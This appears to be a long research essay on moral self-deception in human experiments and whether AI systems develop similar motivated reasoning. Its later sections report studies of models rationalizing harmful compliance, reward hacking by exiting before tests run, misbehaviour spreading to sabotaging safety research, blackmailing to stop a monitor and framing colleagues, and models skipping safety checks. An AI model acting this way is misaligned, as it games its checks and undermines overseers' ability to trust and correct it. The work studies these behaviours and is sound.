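Some people instead try to keep their interests from biasing their judgement. Hearing about a bonus early can bias advice, so an adviser who wants to be honest has a reason to hear about it late. In *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility*, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023) offered this choice in a series of online experiments with 9,323 advisers.

Each adviser recommended one of two products to a client. Product A had a 60% chance of paying the client $2. Product B's chance was equally likely to be 80% or 40%. The adviser saw the result of one random draw from product B and learned which product would earn her 15 cents if she recommended it. A winning draw raises B's chance of paying to 67%, and a losing draw lowers it to 50%, so an honest adviser recommends B after a win and A after a loss. An adviser could deceive herself just by giving the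 draw too little weight. If she ignored it, she would put B's chance at 60%, the same as A's, and could recommend whichever product paid her without feeling that she had cheated anyone.

Every adviser saw both the draw and the bonus before making her recommendation, but she could choose which to see first. When the choice was free, 45% of a general online sample asked to see the draw first, which let them judge the product before they knew their own interest. Among people who said they worked in finance, insurance or law, 55% did. The rest of each group asked to see the bonus first. This near-even split could mean that most advisers did not care about the order, so the researchers also put a price on the choice. In that version, 30% would pay to see the draw first and 41% would pay to see the bonus first.

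Each adviser then had a 75% chance of getting the order they had asked for. Among advisers who got that order and faced a conflict of interest, those who had asked to see the bonus first were 19 to 20 percentage points more likely to recommend the product that paid them than those who had asked to see the draw first. There was no gap among advisers who got the opposite order. Advisers who had wanted to see the bonus first gave more honest advice when they had to look at the draw first. The gap therefore can't be due only to more selfish people choosing a different order.

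These results come closer to passing the search test than any from the hidden-information game, because many advisers paid for the conditions in which they would give more self-serving advice. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia note a philosophical worry that people cannot deceive themselves on purpose, because they would be aware of their intention. In their experiment, asking to see the bonus first did not stop it from influencing the advice. However, an adviser might pay to see her bonus first simply out of curiosity, without planning to deceive herself.

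The evidence that advisers distorted their beliefs is also weaker than their recommendations might suggest. Advisers gave too little weight to draws that went against their interest, as one would expect if they were fooling themselves. But those who asked to see the bonus first, and did, gave less weight to all draws, including those in their favour. Much of the effect of order may therefore arise because people pay less attention to whatever they see second. There were only weak signs that these advisers were also especially inattentive to bad news.

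### Staying ignorant in order to be generous

Ignorance can also protect a good intention. Someone who thinks she should help a friend whatever the sacrifice, but expects to waver if the sacrifice is large, can promise to help before she asks what is involved. Grossman and Hua describe the generous ignorance found in studies by Moradi and by Kandul and Ritov as a form of "cooperating without looking".

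As in the hidden-information game, a fair-minded person's preferences over payoffs give her no reason to stay ignorant. She gains from ignorance only if she distrusts the choice she would make if she knew the facts. Such ignorance can be mistaken for the selfish kind, because in both cases a person declines free information that bears on a moral choice.

Grossman and Hua call such ignorance "rare and fragile". That is compatible with roughly half of advisers choosing to judge the product first, because those advisers gave up very little. They still learned about the bonus before making a recommendation, whereas a person who agrees to help without asking what it will take may end up giving far more than she would like. The advisers were also offered their safeguard as one of two equally prominent options, so they didn't have to think of it themselves.

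### Do people foresee their own bias?

Several of Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's results suggest that some advisers who chose to look at the product first suspected that their judgement needed protection. Those who asked to see the draw first behaved more morally in a separate task, where they always faced a conflict of interest. They were also more likely to accept a stronger safeguard, never learning about their bonus. A belief that looking at the product first is the proper way to do the job could explain some of this, but it explains less well why 30% would pay for the order they wanted.

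When the researchers reduced what advisers could gain from distorting their beliefs, only 13% asked to see the bonus first. This is consistent with advisers knowing how the bonus will affect their judgement, though they may also be less curious about a bonus that matters less. Raising the gain did not increase requests by a similar amount. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia suggest that advisers feel less moral conflict when the bonus is large, and so have less need to distort their beliefs.

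In a further experiment, other participants chose whether advisers would look at the product or hear about their bonus first. They chose the product first more often when their own pay depended on the client's earnings than when it depended on the adviser's. Curiosity can't explain this, because they did not see the information themselves. At least some people therefore understand that hearing about a bonus first makes advice worse. But these participants were predicting other people's behaviour, and people may recognise a bias in others without expecting it in themselves.

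Some of those who guard their judgement likely foresee the bias, though probably fewer than the 30% who would pay to guard it. Foresight alone did not protect them. Advisers who asked to judge the product first but had to see the bonus first gave advice no more honest than that of advisers who asked to see the bonus first but had to judge the product first.

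## Does this evidence count against the claim that agents avoid fooling their own values?

Among Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's advisers, 30% would pay to judge the product before hearing about their bonus, and 41% would pay to hear about the bonus first, which left their judgement open to bias. Some alignment researchers argue that an agent with real values has no reason to do what the 41% did, because an agent that fools itself gets less of what it values. They add that people do not normally plan their lives around tricking themselves. Whether people who make excuses refute this argument depends on exactly what it claims.

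### Wanting to work hard and wanting good ratings

The argument starts as a criticism of a common way of designing AI systems, in which one part, the actor, proposes plans and another, the grader, scores them. Suppose designers who want a system that makes diamonds build a grader that predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce, and an actor whose main or only goal is a high score. The critics call this *grader optimization*. Such an actor would choose a plan that confuses the grader into predicting a billion diamonds over a plan that would really produce a thousand.

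They illustrate the problem with a mother whose son misbehaves at school. In one version, she somehow makes him care about working hard, and in the other, about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. Both boys improve at first. But the boy who cares about ratings gradually learns how his mother judges. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so she slightly overrates any plan that involves being near the gym, and he starts to spend time there instead of working. If he became far more intelligent, he might discover some meaningless scribble that she would rate above any amount of homework. The boy who cares about work would have no reason to draw it, because drawing it is not work.

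The critics do not object to evaluating plans. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with her brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not a grader optimizer, because her goal is a fun day. If she thought of a sixth plan and knew that it would only sound fun, she would reject it, whereas a grader optimizer, whose only goal is to find the most fun-sounding plan, would accept it. The critics also do not object to scoring an AI system during training, since the scores may shape the system's values without the system coming to value the scores themselves.

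### The optimizer's curse

Even a careful planner tends to overrate the plan she picks. Her ratings contain errors, and a plan is more likely to get the top rating if she has overrated it. This is the *optimizer's curse*, and it gets stronger as she compares more plans.

Suppose the true values of plans and the errors in her ratings both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If she compares five plans, the top-rated plan has an average rating of about 1.6 and an average true value of about 0.8. If she compares 1,000, those averages rise to about 4.6 and 2.3. She overrates the top plan by more, but she also gets a better plan. She can correct for the overrating by halving every rating.

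The danger comes from rare plans that fool her completely. Suppose one plan in a million is worthless but contains something that makes her rate it above every plan without it. If she considers five plans, she has a one in 200,000 chance of finding such a plan. If she rates all of the nearly ten million versions of the earlier ten-step plan, she will almost certainly find one and choose it. Halving her ratings does not help, because that correction assumes she knows how large her errors can be.

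The curse therefore varies in severity. A scientist who is grumpy while considering one of three projects may pick the wrong one, but the harm is limited. The curse is most severe for an agent that ranks every possible plan or cares only about the score.

An excuse-seeker wants the money, so she looks for a selfish plan that her conscience will approve rather than the plan it rates highest, which would probably be a generous one. But she benefits from errors in the same way. If her conscience wrongly approves one selfish plan in 20, and the errors are independent, she has a 5% chance of finding an excuse when she considers one selfish plan and a 64% chance when she considers 20.

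### Reflection as a safeguard

The proponents think an agent with real values can avoid the worst of the curse because it can think about its own thinking. An agent that values diamonds can predict that if it searches every possible plan for the most convincing one, it will find a deceptive plan that produces few diamonds. So it has a reason to plan differently, such as by comparing a few promising improvements to its factory. It may still make mistakes, but it doesn't want to. The proponents expect smart, reflective agents to avoid duping themselves whatever they value, and think people avoid it for the same reason.

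In their example, the boy who values work is talking to friends about a video game and predicts that he will daydream about it in his maths class. He looks for an excuse to leave, and asks a classmate about a homework problem. Like a dictator who leaves the payoffs hidden, he is managing what will be on his mind later, but he does it to protect his value. In another example, a man is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. If he knows this about himself, he will stay away from the house and try to change.

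Evidence that people seek out conditions in which they will misjudge their own conduct would count against this argument, but evidence of ordinary mistakes does not.

### Do people already choose by an evaluator's output?

Critics of the argument reply that human brains choose plans more or less by how an internal evaluator scores them, and that any capable AI system would have to do the same. Byrnes (2023), in *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs*, describes how this could lead to self-deception. The brain tends to keep thoughts with positive valence, which roughly means that they seem good, and to throw out those with negative valence. This mostly doesn't affect beliefs, because the brain corrects them when it wrongly predicts what it will see or hear. Someone looking into an empty wallet cannot believe it is full of cash, however much she would like to.

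But she can choose where to look. In Byrnes's example, a person who wants to believe that socialists are violent can search for news stories about violent socialists, read the top 50, and avoid thinking too hard about what he is doing. A dictator who does not click the button is also choosing where to look.

The theory would also explain Rabin's observation that people look for ways out of their obligations but not for new obligations. Byrnes suggests that a person working out how to open a coconut keeps the open coconut in mind, and the appeal of that thought keeps her going. But to work out how her own product design might fail, she has to keep the failure in mind, which is unpleasant, so she tends to stop early. Looking for reasons she is allowed to keep the money should likewise feel easier than looking for reasons she isn't.

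*Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* gives a related explanation. If lions maul someone on a trip, her brain should become less inclined to propose such trips. But if her brain treats unwelcome information the same way, she may learn not to check unpleasant facts. *Human preferences as RL critic values* goes further and suggests that a critic, the part of a learning system that judges how good things are, may govern most human behaviour.

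These theories of the brain don't come from experiments on moral excuses. Proponents of the claim can accept much of them, because a person can use an evaluator to choose her thoughts without wanting a high score from it. In the same way, the woman with five plans wants a fun day, not a plan that sounds fun.

However, this reply weakens the appeal to reflection. The proponents themselves hold that choosing what to think about next is a decision like any other, steered by whichever values are active at the time. If a dictator's wish for an extra dollar is active, it will steer her away from the thought that she ought to check the payoffs. Reflection can therefore protect a value only if that value has enough influence over what the person reflects on.

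Byrnes describes one way unwelcome thoughts get through anyway. A parent whose child has missed a curfew imagines accidents and arrests, even though these thoughts are unappealing. Byrnes attributes this to involuntary attention, which keeps the mind on a source of anxiety as an itch keeps it on an arm. If he is right, a mechanism separate from people's values helps stop them from ignoring bad news, and an agent without it would have to rely more on its values.

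### Two planners in one head

*Why Motivated Reasoning?* gives the example of a person playing the strategy game Civilization at 10 pm who knows that he should get ready for bed. He then thinks that this turn isn't a natural stopping point, and that going to bed half an hour late isn't so bad. According to the paper, it feels as if the brain evaluates plans in two ways. A short-range planner favours whatever will feel good soon, while a long-range planner considers the future, other people's reactions and what the person has learned is right or wrong. The short-range planner tries out thoughts until one satisfies the long-range planner enough for the game to continue.

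The account treats this as an accident of evolution. General-purpose long-range planning is new, and the older planner handles it like everything else, by producing whatever output leads to something pleasant. A more familiar theory holds that motivated reasoning evolved because it helps people negotiate with others. That theory has trouble explaining the game player, who has no audience, and people who insist they did nothing wrong when an apology would obviously serve them better.

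In a comment on *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, Byrnes argues that motivated reasoning needs no special explanation, because any process that searches for thoughts that seem good will find ones that leave out unpleasant possibilities. Another commenter points to gamblers who overrate their next lottery ticket, where the only apparent benefit to the short-range planner is the pleasant belief itself. A third compares motivated reasoning to reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers intended.

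The two-planner account rests on introspection and a few anecdotes, and it only partly fits the laboratory experiments. In a dictator game, the dictator gets her extra dollar and feels guilty at about the same time, so the conflict is more between money and fairness than between now and later. But the account shows how someone could search for an excuse without deciding to deceive herself. That would answer the objection that a person who set out to fool herself would notice she was doing it.

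The two-planner account also complicates the proponents' case against grader optimization. One of their objections is that the actor tries to trick the grader while the grader tries not to be tricked, which wastes effort even when the grader succeeds. If the account is right, the human mind has the same flaw, so people are a poor example of agents without it.

### Applying the four tests

The evidence for *restraint* is good. Many people choose fairly when the facts are plain, and some of the same people choose selfishly when ignorance gives them an excuse, though fewer than comparisons between different groups suggest.

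The *rating* test gives the weakest results. People think lying about a die roll is less unethical after they see the better number on a spare roll. But students who lost a coin toss and took the good task anyway rated themselves far below those who won the toss, which suggests that most of them knew what they had done. If Spiekermann and Weiss are right about norms, some dictators who stay ignorant fully meet their own standard, so their favourable rating is correct and they have no error to exploit.

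Tests of motive suggest that about a quarter of the people who stay ignorant in the usual hidden-information game do so strategically. That is roughly one participant in ten, which is too many to dismiss as noise.

Some people did *search* for an excuse, or at least avoided a fact, even when this took more effort or money than doing nothing. Some advisers paid to see their bonus first, and some people turned down 10 cents to avoid learning whether an envelope held a donation. But none of the experiments shows anyone inventing an excuse that the experimenter had not supplied.

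This evidence would count fully against the alignment argument only if the same people passed all four tests, and the experiment with advisers comes closest to showing that. Advisers who asked to see the bonus before judging the product gave more honest advice when they had to judge the product first, so they did have a standard that could restrain them. But some may have paid to see the bonus first out of curiosity, and the evidence that they formed distorted beliefs about the product was weak. Some people probably seek out conditions in which they will judge themselves too kindly, but the evidence doesn't prove it.

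### One value against another

Proponents can reply that even these people are not fooling their own values. An adviser may care about both honesty and money. If she arranges to see the bonus first, she gets around her concern for honesty to satisfy her wish for money. She has not fooled herself about that wish, because it is actually satisfied.

This reply is correct, but it rescues only the narrower claim that no value works to defeat itself. The experiments are still evidence against the broader claim that a person who has a value will protect it from her other values. The proponents' example of the holiday home concerns this kind of conflict. They predict that the man will side with his kindness and stay away, but some of the advisers did the equivalent of booking the house.

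Some dictators who set fairness aside so easily probably never valued it. But if we define a real value as one that no other desire can get around, the claim that agents avoid fooling their own values becomes true by definition. It then gives us no reason to expect that people or AI systems have real values in this sense.

### Small searches and small errors

The proponents could also point out that these excuses do little harm. Chen and Heese's participants searched only briefly, and the bonus did little to increase the harm they caused. The argument already allows for this mild form of the curse.

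How reassuring this is depends on why people search so little for excuses. If they stop because they are tired or unimaginative, a more capable agent would go further and find better excuses. If they stop because their values hold them back, greater ability need not make things worse. The die-rolling experiment supports the second explanation, since participants seem to have stopped at three rolls when they could easily have kept going. But they may have stopped because more rolls would have ruined the excuse, since a person who rolls nine times to get a six can hardly miss what she is doing. That limit depends on noticing the search, and an agent might search without noticing.

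Critics also worry about larger errors than misjudging small sums of money. People fall for cults and extreme ideologies, sometimes after much thought. Proponents answer that other people have usually shaped these ideas to win converts, so the victims did not seek them out. This is often true, but some people seem to reach strange and harmful conclusions while honestly trying to answer hard questions. An AI system as capable as a whole society might have to do as much thinking as one, which would give it more chances than a single person to reach such a conclusion. The excuse experiments cannot settle this because none lasted long enough for anyone to reason their way into an ideology.

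### Which agents count as reflective?

The claim predicts that reflective agents will guard their judgement. About half of the advisers chose to judge the product first when the choice was free, which is some support. If the others were less reflective, the results would fit the claim well.

Researchers would need to measure reflection separately from self-deception, because the claim can't be tested if everyone who fools themselves is counted as unreflective. Cognitive ability is an imperfect measure, since clever people don't always examine their own thinking. Still, Chen and Heese's early finding that the bias was stronger among abler people is a reason not to assume that more capable agents will fool themselves less.

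Byrnes makes a more useful prediction, which is that people guard against self-deception when being wrong hurts them. Few people deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong and so learn to check. People are much more prone to motivated reasoning about politics, where a false belief rarely harms them directly. Moral excuses are similar, because when a dictator wrongly assumes that her choice does no harm, the recipient suffers and the dictator may never find out.

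If this is right, everyday planning is a misleading guide to moral judgement. People seldom fool themselves about how to spend an afternoon, as the proponents say, but that is because experience corrects them. Byrnes thinks people can learn to check their beliefs in other areas too, by making it less painful to be wrong and by taking pride in looking for flaws in their own plans. Those habits take deliberate effort, so we have little reason to expect every intelligent agent to have them.

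### Is a good conscience a grader?

In the self-signalling models, a person wants, among other things, to think well of herself, and she benefits from a favourable judgement whether or not she deserves it. To that extent, she is like the boy who cares about his mother's ratings, except that she also gives the ratings.

In the earlier worked example, the dictator who is fair only for the sake of her self-image stays ignorant when she can, while one who cares enough about the recipient never chooses to. The two boys differ in the same way, although economists developed this model for other reasons.

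On this reading, the experiments support the warning that an agent motivated by an evaluation will exploit the evaluation's errors. But they weaken the idea that people show how to avoid this problem, since many people seem to be partly motivated by an evaluation of themselves. This is only a small case of grader optimization, however, because self-image is one motive among several. A person who cared only about self-image would have no reason to keep the dollar.

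The evidence can also be read another way. Rabin's consumer only has to stay within a moral limit and has no wish for a good rating, and his model fitted Feiler's students better than the self-image model did. If most excuse-makers are like her, they are pursuing something else and treating morality as an obstacle, rather than optimizing a grader even on a small scale.

### What carries over to AI systems

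Rabin's consumer may offer designers the more practical lesson. A designer might give an AI system a goal and a rule that forbids any plan with more than a 5% chance of serious harm. If the system also decides what to investigate, it could satisfy the rule as the consumer does, by leaving a 4% estimate unexamined or by favoring sources that keep the estimate just under the limit. The rule would not have this weakness if the system wanted to prevent harm, because the system would then have a reason to find out how likely harm is.

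The human evidence is less relevant to an agent with only one value. The advisers who sought an excuse had a competing interest in money. An agent that values only diamonds has no competing interest that would motivate it to approve a plan that yields fewer diamonds. But an AI system that people would want to use will probably need several values, such as finishing a task, obeying the law and being honest with its users, and these can conflict, as they do for a dictator in the dictator game.

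Critics argue that a problem remains even if the system has only one value, such as making diamonds. Suppose it could save energy by letting some impurities into its diamonds. It would have to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond, and its answer might differ from its designers'. The designers would then see it as exploiting an error in the value they gave it, much as a grader optimizer exploits an error in the grader. Proponents reply that the system doesn't want to widen the difference between its definition and the designers'. It wants to keep making what it now considers diamonds, so it would be wary of relaxing its definition.

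Both sides have a point. In experiments on competing standards, people who divided joint earnings tended to favour whichever recognised standard of fairness paid them more, and they could do so without believing anything false. This suggests that a vague concept is most likely to drift when the drift serves some other interest. An agent has a weak interest of this kind if it makes impure diamonds in order to make more diamonds, and a stronger one if it also wants to save money.

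Whether this evidence counts against the claim also depends on why people make excuses. If the two-planner account is right, motivated reasoning is an accident of human evolution, and engineers who build a planner from scratch might avoid it. If Byrnes is right that it comes from the way brains learn which thoughts to keep, AI systems that learn in a similar way should develop it too. He expects that they will, "but maybe it doesn't matter too much". Dictator-game experiments cannot decide between these accounts because they only test humans.

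## Do language models trained by reward justify themselves in a similar way?

Researchers can directly test Byrnes's expectation that AI systems will develop motivated reasoning. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Researchers can therefore reward one kind of answer, tell the model to follow a principle that forbids it, and read how the model reasons from the principle to the rewarded answer.

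Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, used rewards to train Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. In one setting, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests, such as one for instructions on robbing a bank. In each of the other four, they rewarded it for preferring safe options to risky ones, risky to safe, immediate payoffs to delayed ones, or delayed to immediate. The model wrote 16 answers to each training question, and the researchers updated it using the best and the worst. After ten passes through about 230 questions, it was usually getting the maximum score. The researchers penalised badly formatted answers, but did not directly reward or penalise the content of the reasoning.

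They then tested the model on about 60 new questions and added a "constitution", a list of principles opposed to what they had rewarded. The more training a model had, the more often it broke the constitution and the more strained its reasoning was. In one chain of thought, the model wrote that a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people and so help combat racism. In another case, where the constitution's principle was to seek the greatest long-term benefit, the model dismissed the larger, later payoff with "I may not even need it in a year".

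Howe and Carroll call reasoning *motivated* when it works toward a conclusion fixed in advance. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite score each chain of thought from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and the scores rose over training in all five settings. One of the researchers scored 50 examples from one setting by hand. These scores matched Gemini's exactly on 27 examples and were within a point on 46. That is good agreement, but both sets of scores were based only on the text, so they can't establish whether the model had settled on its answer before it began to reason.

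The prompt may have encouraged some of the excuses. Except in the harmful-request setting, Howe and Carroll asked the model for the answer it thought correct before taking it through the constitution. Text that follows a stated answer tends to support it, however the model reached that answer. When they just told the models to follow the constitution, the models complied more. But compliance still fell with training in most settings, so the prompt doesn't fully explain the result. They ran each experiment only once, on one small model, so the common direction across settings is more informative than the size of any one change.

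In a part of the study that resembles the rating test, Howe and Carroll asked a copy of Llama 3 8B without the extra training to judge whether the trained model's answers followed the constitution. As training went on, there were more violations that the copy caught when it saw only the answer but approved when it also saw the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made this mistake on at most two of 60 answers. The excuses therefore improved an answer's rating without improving the answer, but mainly when the judge was weak. Because the judge was rating another model's answers, the experiment does not show how the trained model would have judged its own.

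### Answers that come before the reasoning

*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) looked for signs of motivated reasoning inside three language models, Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an expert's supposed answer. If a model answers B without the hint and A with it, but never mentions the hint in its reasoning, the reasoning leaves out what changed the answer.

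The researchers trained probes, which are small predictors that use the numbers a model computes internally. Before the model had written any reasoning, a probe could predict whether the model would switch to the hinted answer about as well as GPT-5-nano could after reading all of the reasoning. A probe applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano.

This suggests that the answer is often partly settled before the reasoning starts. But the probe may be detecting only the model's uncertainty, which makes it more likely to follow a hint. The models also had nothing to gain from following the hints, so this is evidence of rationalisation rather than of excuses for selfishness.

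Language models do not pick up every human bias of this kind from human writing. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of political reasoning and found that models without an assigned persona did not appear to reason as people do. This is some evidence that the excuses in Howe and Carroll's study came from the conflict the researchers created, though political reasoning is a very different task.

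### Permission to cheat

Reinforcement learning can also reward cheating. In one form of reward hacking, a model that has to write a program makes it exit before the tests run, so that no test fails. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic that models which learned such tricks also began to misbehave elsewhere, for example by sabotaging safety research. When the training prompt said that hacking was acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*, the models still hacked, but the misbehaviour did not spread.

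Jose and Stastny reproduced the result with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution would fail. They then scored the model on ten measures of misbehaviour, including whether it would use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and whether it would frame a colleague. In each of five runs, models that hacked without permission averaged between 0.25 and 0.36, where higher is worse. Models that hacked after a prompt called hacking "aligned behavior in this case" scored about the same as models that never learned to hack.

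The content of the prompt seems to matter. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that after training on examples of hacked code, Qwen 2 7B hacked less if the training prompts had asked for hacks. Four unrelated instructions worked much worse.

However, the model may just learn to hack when it sees a particular prompt. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models hacked almost every time with a training prompt and almost never after the researchers removed it. The sentence added for training stated that the test would pass, not that the shortcut was acceptable, so the result can be explained without assuming that the model changed its view of what is permissible. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) raises the related worry that common interventions can hide wider misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it.

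The spread of misbehaviour is also hard to reproduce. Jose and Stastny report that in 2026 Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. Other researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B to hack in many coding environments and found almost no wider misbehaviour, even after adding a prompt describing hacking as evil.

### The parallel with self-signalling

The observer in self-signalling theory would see a model that hacks its reward without permission as a cheat, but one that hacks after being told it may as following instructions. Training might then make the model more like whichever character best explains the hack. This account fits with Jose and Stastny's view that models learn to associate reward hacking with broader misalignment from the text used early in training.

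Some evidence suggests that a language model can respond to choice in a similar way. In people, a freely chosen act reveals more about the person than one done under orders. *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) reports that GPT-4o shows humanlike patterns of cognitive consistency, and that free choice affects them. But a model could also produce these patterns by imitating how people write about their choices.

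Even if the parallel holds, it covers only half of the theory, because a self-signaller also acts to influence what she will infer about herself. The permission experiments give no sign that such an inference affected the models' behaviour. The models hacked with or without permission, whereas people are more likely to choose selfishly when they have an excuse. The researchers wrote the permission, so the models did nothing to obtain it.

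Jose and Stastny's main experiment is a further problem for the parallel. If a favourable view of hacking stopped the spread, instilling that view beforehand should help. They trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model then described hacking favourably, defended it when challenged and rated its own hacks more highly. But once it had learned to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than every run without the documents.

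The documents had already made the model somewhat more likely to blackmail before it learned to hack, but the difference remained when Jose and Stastny left out the blackmail measure. They suspect that the documents strengthened the link between hacking and misalignment instead of breaking it. They tested only one model in one environment, but the result is still a good reason not to assume that a model's statements about its own conduct reflect the judgement that governs its behaviour.

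### Language models in excuse experiments

Nobody seems to have published results yet from a language model playing the hidden-information game. Hua (2026) has registered a plan for such a study, *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*. In April 2026, Hua still listed it as in development, with an end date of 31 December.

The model will play with the payoffs shown, with the payoffs hidden, and in a placebo version where all the money goes to the decision maker. Hua will count the results as moral wiggle room only if the model looks at the payoffs less often when another party is affected than in the placebo, and chooses selfishly more often when the payoffs are hidden than when they are shown. The first condition is not enough by itself because a purely selfish player would also meet it. Hua predicts that neither pattern will appear, reasoning that a language model has no self-image to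 protect.

A null result would be hard to interpret. One of Hua's six prompts tells the model to maximise the decision maker's payoff and another tells it to follow norms of fairness, but none gives it both aims, so the model might make no excuses because it has no conflict between them. The samples are also small. With 40 runs in each condition and rates near one half, chance could move a difference by about 22 points either way, which is more than the average difference of 16 points that Exley and Kessler found in humans.

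The plain dictator game provides a baseline. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested ten models and found four of them consistently more generous than people. Since their game offered no excuse for selfishness, it can show at most that a model resists keeping the money, and a model with no use for money isn't tempted to keep it.

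The closest published test concerns safety checks instead of money. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) had four models decide whether to launch an imaginary product at once or inspect safety evidence first. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. A follow-up with 50 selected scenarios varied the penalty for inspecting and its possible consequences.

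| Model | Inspected when free | Free, but with a duty to act and possible delay or cancellation | Inspected at a cost of 60 points, no duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 90% | 32% |

Only o3 behaved much like a person looking for an excuse, and the risk that an inspection would cancel the launch explains most of that behavior. When Tafveez removed that risk but kept the duty to fix problems, o3 inspected 86% of the time. A model that only maximizes its score has a reason to avoid an inspection that could cancel the launch, even without an excuse. Skipping the inspection the other 14% of the time is closer to the human pattern, but this result comes from a small set of scenarios that Tafveez chose partly because models already tended to skip the evidence in them.

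When inspecting meant losing 60 points, adding the duty and possible cancellation made GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 inspect more often, whereas someone who wanted to avoid an obligation would have inspected less. GPT-5.5's inspection rate rose from 33% to 55%, and Opus 4.8's from 72% to 96%.

The models' explanations were less informative than their choices. Nearly all of them compared expected gains and losses, and none of the explanations for skipping the evidence cited a wish to stay ignorant. If every problem would cause a failed launch, inspecting is worth 150 points times the chance of a problem, or 15 points at 10% and 105 points at 70%. A model that made this calculation would not give up 30 points to inspect at 10%, but would give up 60 at 70%. But in the main experiment, raising the chance from 10% to 70% increased inspections by at most 21 percentage points. Like people, the models gave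 a respectable reason that only partly described what they did. Tafveez adds that the coding rules favoured the expected-value label, and that a hidden motive might never appear in an explanation.

### What would count as a model fooling its own judgement?

To pass the test of restraint, a model would need both a goal and a standard that limits how it pursues that goal. Howe and Carroll's method could supply the goal, for example by rewarding a model for earning money. Researchers would then have to show that the model still chose fairly when the payoffs were plain, and selfishly when it could avoid learning them.

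Finding a moral self-assessment at all is harder. Jose and Stastny's results suggest that asking the model to rate itself is not enough. Even a sincere moral judgement may have little influence on a model's decisions. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), people took a patient's responsibility for harmful behaviour into account when deciding who should get a kidney, but language models generally refused to and called such allocation unfair.

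Researchers would need to find something inside the model that tracks, across many tasks and wordings, how good its own acts are. They would then have to change it directly and see whether the model's choices changed. A probe alone cannot show that it affects those choices, because a model can contain information without using it. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes, for example, could recover the hinted answer even when the model had not followed the hint.

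If researchers found such an internal assessment, they would still need to show that an excuse raises it without making the act any better. They could show the model the same act, presented as another model's and with nothing at stake, much as Konow used a disinterested control group. Suppose the model condemned the act as another's but approved of it as its own, and stopped using the excuse when researchers prevented the excuse from raising the assessment. Imitation of human writing would then be a poor explanation, because a mere tendency to write excuses would not depend on the assessment.

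To test whether a model seeks out convenient evidence, an experimenter could let it choose what evidence it sees. For example, the model could give up points to consult either a strict reviewer or a lenient one before acting. A preference for the lenient reviewer would be weak evidence of self-justification if that reviewer's approval also earned points, as it often does in reinforcement learning, because the model might only be seeking the points. The experimenter would have to make sure the approval could affect nothing except the model's own judgement of its action.
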